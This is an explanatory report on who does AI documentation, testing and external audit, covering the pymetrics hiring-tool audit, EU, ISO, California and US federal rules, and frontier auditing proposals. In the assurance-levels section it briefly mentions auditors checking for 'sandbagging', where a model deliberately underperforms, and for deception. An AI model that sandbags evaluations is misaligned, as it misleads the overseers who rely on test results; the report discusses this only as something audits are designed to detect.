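# The skills and staff needed for AI documentation, testing and external audit

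## What documentation, testing and external audit involve

Documentation, testing and external audit help people find out what an AI system does and whether to rely on it. Documentation is the written record of the data used to build a system, the tests it went through and the uses its developers intended. Testing, which specialists usually call evaluation, means running the system on chosen tasks to measure what it can do or how it behaves. An audit is a systematic check against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion, and an external audit is one done by people from outside the developer. "Assurance" is a wider term for everything, including audits, that gives people good grounds for confidence in a system.

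The terms documentation, testing and external audit apply both to simple hiring tools and to the most capable general-purpose models. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties organisation, describes proposals that range from audits of single uses to outside assessors working inside AI companies. The work is easier to follow in a small system, such as the software pymetrics used to score job applicants for large employers. That software is unusually open to outside study because the company let university researchers audit it in 2020, and a different research team later obtained the company's records of real applicants.

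### Origins

The standard forms of AI documentation are recent. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a set of questions about how a dataset was created, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues added the model card, a report on a trained model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) built both into a procedure for internal audit, in which a developer's own employees check a product before release. Its stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, and each produces documents. Much of the procedure comes from older industries, including the design history file that makers of medical devices must keep. The paper illustrates the procedure with two invented clients, so it offers no evidence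 of how well the procedure works in practice.

### The developer's record

Applicants to a pymetrics client played a dozen short games based on psychological experiments. Software turned their play into numbers, a model used the numbers to score each applicant, and the employer saw each person as "highly recommended", "recommended" or "not recommended". *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics built a separate model for each client's job from three sets of data. The "in group" contained gameplay data from 50 to 100 of the client's strong performers. The "out group" was a sample of past players chosen to represent likely applicants. Pymetrics used the "bias group", usually more than 10,000 people who had voluntarily reported their race and gender, only for testing.

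A useful record covers where each data set came from, who is missing from it and what staff did to the data. By default, pymetrics dropped players who had skipped more than two games and filled the remaining gaps with the median value. Nobody could work out such choices from the scores alone. For every model, the data scientist also filled in a checklist of more than 100 questions by hand, copying out accuracy figures and pass rates and explaining any departure from the standard method. A second data scientist read the checklist before release. The company offered clients a less detailed technical overview under a non-disclosure agreement.

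### Tests of accuracy and bias

Staff measured a model's accuracy by how well it picked out people who played like the client's strong performers. A good result does not show that the people it picks will do the job well, which is harder to determine.

To test for bias, pymetrics used the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines. The tester works out the share of each group that the model recommends, then divides it by the share for the most recommended group to get the impact ratio. If a model recommends 60% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40/60, or 0.67. A ratio below 0.8 suggests "adverse impact" if the gap is also too large to be explained by chance. The company's stated policy was to release a model only if the ratio was at least 0.8 at two different cut-off scores. The data scientist reads the results first, and retrains or abandons the model if they are bad.

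### The outside audit

Northeastern University and pymetrics signed a contract in March 2020, and Christo Wilson's team spent three months on the audit, according to the trade newsletter HR Brew (2022). The auditors set out to answer five questions. Does the code compute the four-fifths test correctly? Do the models use race or gender as an input? Could a client get a biased model past the checks by supplying doctored data? What stops a careless or dishonest employee from releasing a biased model? Do the assumptions the company makes when cleaning its data undermine the bias test?

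To answer these questions, the team read the code in eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with results and commentary. One was a blank template, and the other seven came from finished client projects. One of those seven came with the project's full data. The auditors did not share their test plans.

Wilson and colleagues found that the code computed the ratio correctly and that the models used no demographic data. They tried to get a biased model past the checks with manipulated client data, and failed. The gaps in the data differed between racial groups, but filling them by other methods hardly changed the bias results. The software's one real weakness was that it let a data scientist upload a model without running the bias test. They judged that the checklist and the second reviewer guarded against this reasonably well.

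The audit produced a report for pymetrics, which planned to pass it to clients, and then a published paper that regulators, other auditors and the public could read. The team concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to a long list of exclusions. For example, the team did not examine whether the games measure abilities that matter for a job, because as computer scientists they lacked the expertise.

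### How a fault in one activity weakens the next

The bias test depended on the bias group, which depended on an optional survey. pymetrics told the auditors that more than 75% of players completed the survey. The auditors could not directly check the make-up of the group, so they relied on the company's own study of about 40,000 applicants at four employers. That study found no sign that some groups were more reluctant to answer than others.

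The later team had the applicants' records. Their paper, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, so only 772 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. The 60% figure may not contradict the 75%, since employers decide whether pymetrics can collect demographic data at all, and the two figures may count different people.

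The tool passes when results are pooled across all positions. It recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When each position is assessed separately, 10.62% of the testable positions show adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.32% on Asian applicants. Pooling can hide such differences. If the tool favours men by 60% to 40% for one job and women by the same margin for another, the combined figures look even. Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing records to conceal further cases. They note that adverse impact is a ground for investigation and does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked for comment.

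None of this shows that the 2020 auditors made a mistake. They checked the tests that pymetrics ran before release, and the agreed scope excluded the company's later re-testing on real applicants. Still, someone who had heard only that the tool passed would probably take that to mean more than it did. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), written before the newer figures appeared, presented the audit as an example of good accountability. That seems a fair judgement of how the auditors worked, but a much less fair one of what happened to applicants.

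Where records are missing, auditors have to rebuild them. Raji and colleagues note that documents may be scattered across teams or not exist, in which case an internal auditor can sometimes make the product team write them late, or write them personally. External auditors cannot order this. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an outside study of the part of the social network's code that was available, lists the points where it got stuck and an insider could have asked an engineer. *Pramana* (2026) says that auditing a closed hiring system means reconstructing each candidate's score from logs after the fact. The paper promotes its own logging protocol, which gives its writers an interest in the problem looking serious, but the point is consistent with *Access Denied* (2025), which argues that background documentation would make audits more efficient and more useful.

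### Evaluation and audit, inside and outside

In practice the terms overlap. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, observes that what some people call evaluation can involve nearly the same techniques as an audit, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations. The useful distinction is that an audit concludes whether a system meets a standard. A ratio of 0.90, for example, is an evaluation result that becomes part of an audit when someone compares it with a threshold fixed in advance, checks that it came from the right data and reports whether the system passed.

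An auditor need not run the tests personally. In *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), the auditing firm BABL AI reviews pymetrics for Harver. The lead auditor gives an opinion on the company's own assertions about its bias testing, and the company is responsible for the honesty of the documents it submits. BABL AI wrote in the report that no generally accepted standards for such audits existed, and repeated this in its 2025 report of the same title.

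An auditor can examine a system's code, data and outputs, or an organisation's procedures, such as whether it keeps adequate technical records or has a second person approve each release. Wilson's team did some of each. They checked the arithmetic of the impact ratio in the code and assessed the checklist and the review that followed it. A good result on one kind of audit is fairly weak evidence about the other, because a company with careful sign-off can still release a bad model, and a company that releases a sound model may have no procedure that would catch flaws in the next one.

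Internal auditors work for the developer but did not build the product. Before release, they can see training data and unfinished versions and talk to the engineers. However, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent and that companies rarely share the results. External auditors have less access and often see only the system's outputs.

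External auditors can find faults in a system even with limited access. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) describes an audit of two commercial personality-prediction services, done without the vendors' help. As *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) recounts, both services gave unstable results when the auditors changed something as irrelevant as a résumé's file format. The 2022 paper uses the term "cooperative audit" for the arrangement at pymetrics, where outsiders worked with the company's help.

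### Three ways to obtain expertise

A developer that lacks the skills for this work can hire staff, contract specialists or engage an independent auditor.

Employees get to know the system best and can start work while it is still being developed. However, they are an ongoing expense, and they work under the people whose product they are checking. Bogen says that internal teams may need approval from the organisation's leaders to investigate a question or share a result, and cites research finding that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations.

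A contractor works to the developer's instructions for a limited time. Red teamers, who try to make a system fail or cause harm, are often contractors, as are consultants who organize a company's documents before an audit. The developer gets expertise it may need only occasionally without creating a permanent post. However, it has to spend time explaining the system, and specialists are expensive, which is harder on small companies. A contractor who wants to be hired again also has a reason to soften the findings.

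An independent auditor decides what to test and is responsible for the conclusion. This arrangement earns the most trust, but the audit takes longer to start and depends on whatever access the company grants. Funding is awkward because the company being audited often pays. Bogen compares two cases from hiring. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, hired the auditing firm ORCAA, then required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. The report did not disclose how far HireVue had influenced its wording. pymetrics also paid for its audit, but through a research grant to the auditors' university, with all the money due before the auditors delivered their findings. The contract barred pymetrics from editing or suppressing those findings. The auditors, Wilson and colleagues, defended taking the money by arguing that a norm of unpaid audits would exclude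 anyone who could not afford to work for free.

Even this arrangement drew criticism from other scholars over apparent conflicts of interest. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the methods or results. The parties had also agreed beforehand that the auditors would not question the company's choice of fairness measure. Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* reports that before seeing the code, Wilson had to promise not to take a job with any competitor. Payment alone therefore does not distinguish an independent auditor from a contractor. Who chooses the questions and who may publish the answers matter more, and an auditor can be more or less independent in both respects.

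### Organisational capacity

However a developer obtains expertise, the number of experts is a poor measure of what it can do with them. Organisational capacity here means people, time, authority, tools and access together. At pymetrics, the second reviewer's check was useful only if that person had the hours to read a 100-question checklist and the authority to stop a release. Raji and colleagues call internal auditing "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is hard to reconcile with a product team's deadlines. They also want its findings to inform the decision to abandon a product, and a junior employee can rarely make that happen alone.

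The same holds for external auditors. Wilson's team had skilled programmers, a summer to do the work, computing power supplied by pymetrics and the right to publish. But it lacked the access to check for itself who was in the bias group, and it had no one qualified to judge the games.

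## What laws, codes and standards ask of the people who do the work

The researchers who audited pymetrics decided for themselves that they were not qualified to judge its games. A law or standard can settle such questions in advance by specifying who is competent to do the work, how many people it takes, how independent they must be and who checks. Governments and standards bodies have written a lot about AI documentation, testing and audit since 2023, but most of it describes the work in far more detail than it describes the people who do it.

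### The developer's own staff

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, places heavy duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Article 11 requires the developer to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date, and Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. A company selling a tool like the one at pymetrics would have to record where its data came from, how staff selected and cleaned the data, how they measured accuracy and what discriminatory effects the tool might have. The annex also mentions datasheets and requires test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

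The EU AI Act requires no particular qualification for the people who do this work. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for running the work. Two of its thirteen items concern staff: resource management, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A small firm may scale these policies and procedures to its size. The Act is more explicit about the staff of organisations that use high-risk systems. Article 26 requires these organisations to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Articles 11 and 17 contain no equivalent requirement for the engineers who build and test the systems.

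These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. During 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as toys.

ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023 for AI management systems, deals with staff more directly. Its competence clause requires an organisation to decide what competence each job needs, make sure that people have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence. ISO uses nearly the same clause in its standards on other subjects, such as information security, so the clause isn't specific to AI. A company could satisfy it by deciding that anyone with a statistics degree can run a bias test and keeping the degree certificates on file. The standard sets no minimum qualification that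 an auditor could cite if they thought this was too low.

The AI Act has different rules for the most capable general-purpose models. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

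That chapter requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. A team testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, for instance, would need people who know biology and people who know how to draw out the model's full abilities. The developer must also give the team adequate time, computing power, staffing and access to the model, though it is initially up to the developer to decide what counts as "adequate".

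### Outside assessors in Europe

Article 31 of the AI Act contains the most complete competence rule in the binding texts. It applies to notified bodies, the organisations that EU states approve to assess products against EU law. A notified body must have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, data and computing, and the Act's requirements. It may use outside experts, but it must have enough competence of its own to judge their work. It must be independent of the developer and the developer's competitors, and it may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. A national authority checks all this before approving the body, and that authority must also have enough competent staff. The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025.

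However, many developers of high-risk systems will never deal with a notified body. Under Article 43, developers assess most systems on the Act's own list themselves, including hiring tools. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems and for products where other laws already require it. So a company like pymetrics would check its own bias tests in Europe, and the rules on documentation and quality management would not specify how well qualified the checker had to be.

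The Code of Practice goes further for general-purpose models. In addition to running its own tests, a developer that has signed the safety and security chapter must have independent external evaluators test the model. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. The developer is exempt if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed, or if it searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and must explain itself to the EU's AI Office.

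The second exception is sensible if qualified evaluators are scarce, since a model would otherwise be delayed until someone could test it. But the developer initially decides whether a candidate is good enough, so it could set a very high bar or offer poor terms, then truthfully report that its search had failed. The AI Office would need some expertise of its own to spot this.

Companies can also seek certification that their management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, adding AI-specific ones to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The certifier must define what its auditors need to know, including about AI, and check that they know it. It must also work out and justify how much time each audit needs, which is the closest any of these texts comes to a staffing number. An accreditation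 body then examines the certifier. This involves more layers of checking than most of the American texts provide, but the certifier examines how an organisation works, so the certificate does not show that any particular model passed a test.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. The first creates the independent verification organisation, or IVO, an auditor that the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. Among other things, it must consider whether an applicant is "employing or otherwise engaging personnel with sufficient technical expertise". The law leaves the agency to decide what expertise an IVO needs, how much of it and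 in how many people. The words "otherwise engaging" let an IVO rely on contractors. This makes entry easier for small organisations, though it might also let one qualify by counting contractors it rarely uses.

SB 813 defines its payment rules more precisely than its skill requirements. An IVO may accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but no part of the fee may depend on the result. The IVO must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The pymetrics contract would probably have met the payment rule, but its critics objected to ties closer than payment. The agency will have to decide how many such ties an IVO can have.

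Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but the law gives them a mild incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessment.

The legislature had considered a more ambitious scheme. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood that summer, describes a seven-member commission that would have written two tiers of safety standards, with IVOs applying the higher one. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge audit methods for healthcare, finance, transport and everything else. The final law has no commission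 and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Sensible criteria may be hard to write without such engineers, but including them means that employees of companies an IVO may assess will help decide who qualifies as an IVO.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, which must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must pay an annual fee, supply information about themselves, show their registration number in advertising and sign a statement that they followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry. These rules will make auditors easier to identify and punish.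 But the summary mentions no examination or minimum experience, so a customer would be unwise to treat registration as proof of skill.

An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit, or do the audit if another tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Earlier versions were stricter, requiring a 12-month gap between working for a company and auditing it, whichever came first. The final wording is less restrictive for a small profession in which people often move between developers and auditors, but it is harder to enforce because someone has to judge each relationship separately.

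Licensed accountants are partly exempt from the reporting and independence rules because the California Board of Accountancy already supervises them. That supervision is a reasonable basis for relaxing the independence rules, but it doesn't show whether an accountant can test a model.

Running a register also takes staff. The agency estimated that a July 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The legislature later changed the scheme, so the figure is only a rough guide to the final scheme's cost.

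### Proposals in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, would require the biggest developers to undergo outside assessment. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, whose text is dated 22 July. It has separate rules for two groups of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

A "large" frontier developer is one that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each year it would have to hire a third party to audit whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Nobody licenses these auditors. The developer would choose its own, and neither could have a financial interest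 in the other. The published report would have to list the people who worked on the audit, subject to redactions. In May 2026 Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, which contains a very similar audit requirement, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it.

The bill also requires these audits to follow "generally accepted" auditing approaches and practices. Auditors can do this only if such practices exist, and BABL AI knew of none even for hiring tools, which are a far simpler subject.

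For "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, the bill adds continuous assessment by a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would have to judge whether the company's promises were good enough, while the compliance auditor checks whether the company kept them. It would report at least every six months. To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan describing its methods and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The plan goes to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill refers to, who must find every element adequate. On a natural reading that includes the qualifications, so an official would have to judge whether those people are qualified enough. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise.

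This is probably the strongest check on competence in any of the American texts, but the applicant proposes the qualifications and the bill sets no minimum. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier discussion draft from June 2026 would have had a federal centre set the qualifications for IVOs.

Anthropic took a different approach in a confidential draft bill that it had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws imprecise and promised to rewrite it. Its public proposals in June had been more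 favourable to licensing. They recommended standards for evaluators, exploring a licensing system, and government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Without a licence requirement, the developer hiring an evaluator would presumably have to judge the evaluator's competence.

### The White House Accord

The texts above leave time to find people. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves very little. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It is two pages long and, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control:

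1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else.

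The arrangement is familiar from corporate finance, and it lets the internal checkers reach people with the authority to act. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump described it as morally binding, and Duball calls the result a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Under the first deadlines, set on 3 December, each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committee's first meeting is also targeted for 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing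 a contract.

### The texts compared

None of these texts sets a minimum number of staff. On competence they differ mainly in who makes the judgement.

| Text and status, December 2026 | Who must be competent | How the text defines competence | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 17: law, main duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | The developer's staff, by implication | No definition | The developer; authorities can inspect the records |
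| EU AI Act, Article 31: law, in application since August 2025 | Staff of notified bodies | Experience and knowledge of the relevant AI systems, data, computing and legal requirements | A national authority |
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, published July 2025 | Evaluation teams and external evaluators | Technical skill together with knowledge of the particular risk | The developer, which answers to the EU AI Office |
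| ISO/IEC 42001: voluntary, published 2023 | People whose work affects how the organisation's AI performs | Education, training or experience, at a level the organisation sets | The organisation, then a certifier if it wants a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42006: voluntary, published 2025 | The certifier's auditors | Knowledge of AI and of management-system auditing | An accreditation body |
| California SB 813: law, criteria due by January 2028 | Staff of designated IVOs | "Sufficient technical expertise" | Government Operations Agency |
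| California AB 1405: law, registry due by January 2029 | Registered AI auditors | Mainly rules of conduct and independence | The agency, which can investigate and remove auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits: bill | Third-party auditors | "Demonstrated competence", with experience of using frontier-safety experts | The developer that hires them |
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs: bill | IVO staff and subcontractors | Qualifications that the applicant lists | Under Secretary of Commerce |
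| Anthropic's draft: unenacted, under revision | Outside evaluators | No licence needed | Presumably the developer that hires them |
| White House Accord: voluntary, auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Internal team and external auditor | No definition | Nobody named |

### Whether the texts define expertise

A common complaint about such rules is that they demand expertise without defining it. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argued against the Accord in Fortune, saying that it calls for independent assessment without settling who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main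 risks, and customers would see only a favourable report.

Desai also distinguishes between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. Desai thinks that an assessment needs both and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. It also issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Anthropic, one of the signatories, announced in January 2025. Rules that favoured accredited assessors would bring the firm business and put newer competitors at a disadvantage, including research groups that are good at testing models but have no accreditation. The criticism still holds when checked against the Accord's four points, so the firm's commercial interest matters more for judging the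 proposed remedy. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent review of quality and, "where appropriate", accreditation. The first three would be useful whoever did the work, while the case for accreditation depends on whether accreditors can recognise a good test of a frontier model.

People with quite different aims have complained that AI auditing lacks agreed standards. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures, rules of professional conduct or enough resources for complex audits. Their members would pay for the audits, so they have a reason to make the field look immature. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quoted the letter in its analysis of a bill to build up the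 profession, similarly thought the main obstacle to audit requirements was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, to what standards, and how to ensure that auditors are competent and independent. Miranda Bogen of CDT, commenting on the California laws, likewise told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

The complaint is only partly fair to these texts as a whole. It is fair to the Accord, and to SB 813 at least until the agency publishes its criteria. It is less fair to the Code of Practice, which requires both technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk and so would rule out many applicants, and to Article 31, which names the fields that a notified body's staff must know. But none of the texts specifies how much skill or knowledge is enough, so a reader cannot tell whether a given biologist, engineer or accountant would qualify.

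One reasonable defence of this vagueness is that fixed criteria would soon be out of date. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes AI assessment as an open technical problem, because it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. A statute that named today's techniques could later protect people whose skills had become obsolete. Some drafters clearly anticipated this. SB 813 obliges the agency to review its criteria regularly in light of new technology, and the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence if technical change made an IVO's methods obsolete.

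The defence is stronger for frontier models than for ordinary products. The four-fifths rule that pymetrics used dates from 1978, and someone who could apply it properly ten years ago can do so now, so criteria for people who audit hiring tools would probably last for years. Even for frontier models, some of the job changes slowly. Whatever the model, an auditor has to record evidence, notice when a company has withheld something and resist pressure to soften a finding. A legislature that does not want to fix the details in a statute can leave them to regulations or guidance, as California has done, though the delay means that "sufficient technical expertise" will have no official meaning there until 2028.

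An easier improvement would be to require assessors to publish who did the work and what relevant experience they had. Readers could then judge for themselves whether the assessors were qualified, and legislators would not have to predict which skills will matter in five years. Audit reports under the FRONTIER Act would do part of this by listing the personnel.

### When no qualified assessor is available

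Legal texts cannot show whether the necessary people exist, because an act can require sufficient staff from a certain date whether there are thousands of suitable people or a few dozen. But the texts do show that several drafters were worried about a shortage. One sign is the Code's exception for a failed search. Another is the timetable in the U.S. House of Representatives bill, under which very large developers would have to hire an IVO only from one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement", so the duty would never begin if no such organisation appeared.

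That safeguard may be too weak. As the bill stands, one IVO with room for one client would be enough to start the deadline running for every very large developer. The annual compliance audits have no such safeguard. They would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first became a large developer, whichever came later, regardless of how many competent auditors there were.

In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a set of federal proposals and warned that their third-party audits relied on methods and a certified assessor ecosystem that did not yet exist and were likely to take several years to build. If this is right, a company looking for an auditor by 31 December 2026 will find people with relevant skills but no agreed way to tell which of them are good enough. The Accord has no exception for a company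 that cannot find anyone suitable, but it also does not define "suitable", so a company could engage almost any firm.

The shortage may extend to the officials who check the assessors. A national authority in the EU, California's agency and the Under Secretary would all need staff who can tell a strong assessor from a weak one, and would recruit them from the same pool as the assessors and developers.

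Two of the texts would at least produce some figures. From 2029, anyone will be able to use California's registry to count registered auditors, but not to find out how many are competent. The FRONTIER Act would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry.

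## Analyses of the tasks and the skills they take

Laws and standards seldom specify the skills an assessor needs, but the tasks imply many of them. One of the first tasks is to record where a system's data came from. At pymetrics, this included recording how the software treated players who had skipped games. The person keeping the record needs software skills to find this in the code, and statistics to understand why it matters, because people with gaps in their data may differ from people without them. They also need to know some privacy law if the data include race or gender.

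The table below rates the skills needed for eight tasks, using the same reasoning. The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. E marks a skill essential to the task, and S marks one that helps with part of the task or with some systems.

| Task | Machine learning | Software | Statistics | Subject knowledge | Security | Law | Audit method | Interviewing | Work with affected people |
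|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording data sources | S | E | E | S | | S | | S | S |
| Writing the technical file | E | E | S | S | S | E | | E | |
| Designing a test | E | S | E | E | S | S | S | | S |
| Running the test | E | E | S | | S | | | | |
| Judging harm in a specialist field | S | | S | E | | S | | S | E |
| Examining security | S | E | | | E | | S | S | |
| Checking governance | | | | S | | S | E | E | |
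| Writing the conclusion | S | | E | S | S | S | E | | |

Every task has at least two essential skills. Writing the technical file requires interviewing, because the writer has seldom built the whole system and must get the facts from the people who did. Verma and colleagues note that developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as optional, so the people interviewed may not be forthcoming.

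"Audit method" means knowing how to sample records, trace a claim back to its evidence and write up a finding so that another auditor could check it. People learn it in finance or information security more often than in machine learning. "Work with affected people" means finding the people a system makes decisions about and learning from them what harm it does. For example, a job applicant with a hand tremor might notice at once that a timed game meant to measure attention also measures hand control.

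### Expertise and levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to check a company's safety and security claims using information that the company does not publish. The auditors would need, at a minimum, deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus further specialists for particular dangers such as biological weapons. They expect that, for some years, it will be common for a single organisation to lack some of this expertise. Such an organisation would use subcontractors or join a consortium. For example, a large professional services firm might work with a group that specialises in testing models. In either arrangement, one lead auditor would coordinate the work and take responsibility for the whole audit.

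They argue for such a broad team because of what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. For example, a developer may protect its public product well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, poorly guarded. A thief could then run the model without the product's safeguards. A team of model testers could miss the poor security even if it did its own job perfectly.

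How much expertise an audit needs depends on how much confidence people want from it. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Typical length | Who does the audit | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One evaluation organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Accredited organisations, perhaps with subcontractors for fields such as security and biosafety | $1 million or more |
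| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors, with specialist teams under a lead | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Accredited leads, many subcontractors and probably government | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditors test one system and take most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2 they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments and look for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. AAL-4 auditors would have to detect active deception by the company, which requires people who can inspect computing hardware and verify cryptographic records. In January 2026 the paper judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Even AAL-2 assumes accredited auditors, but the accreditation programme was still only a recommendation in the paper.

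Expertise can conflict with independence, because many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. As a compromise, the paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but allowing other team members to hold them if they disclose it. Someone who has recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. This seems workable, though the paper acknowledges that a lead auditor could end up leading in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work.

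Brundage and colleagues based these recommendations on a review of current AI assessments and on practices in industries such as finance and aviation. They did not test different kinds of teams. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, and such organisations could gain work from the scheme. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the scheme's costs.

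### Who takes part in published audits

Another approach is to count who takes part in documented audits. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) studied audits of system integration, meaning how the parts of an AI system work with each other and with their surroundings. Such an audit might check whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format, or how doctors use its advice. The team screened 4,259 documents and kept 58.

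The documents described at least ten roles in auditing, with an average of three per document. Developers had a role in 46.6% of the documents, auditors and subject experts in 44.8% each, end-users in 39.7% and outside vendors in 25.9%. In one audit of radiology software, a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case in which the AI had failed. The work needed both the radiologist's knowledge of what a missed fracture means for a patient and the data scientist's knowledge of why a model might miss one.

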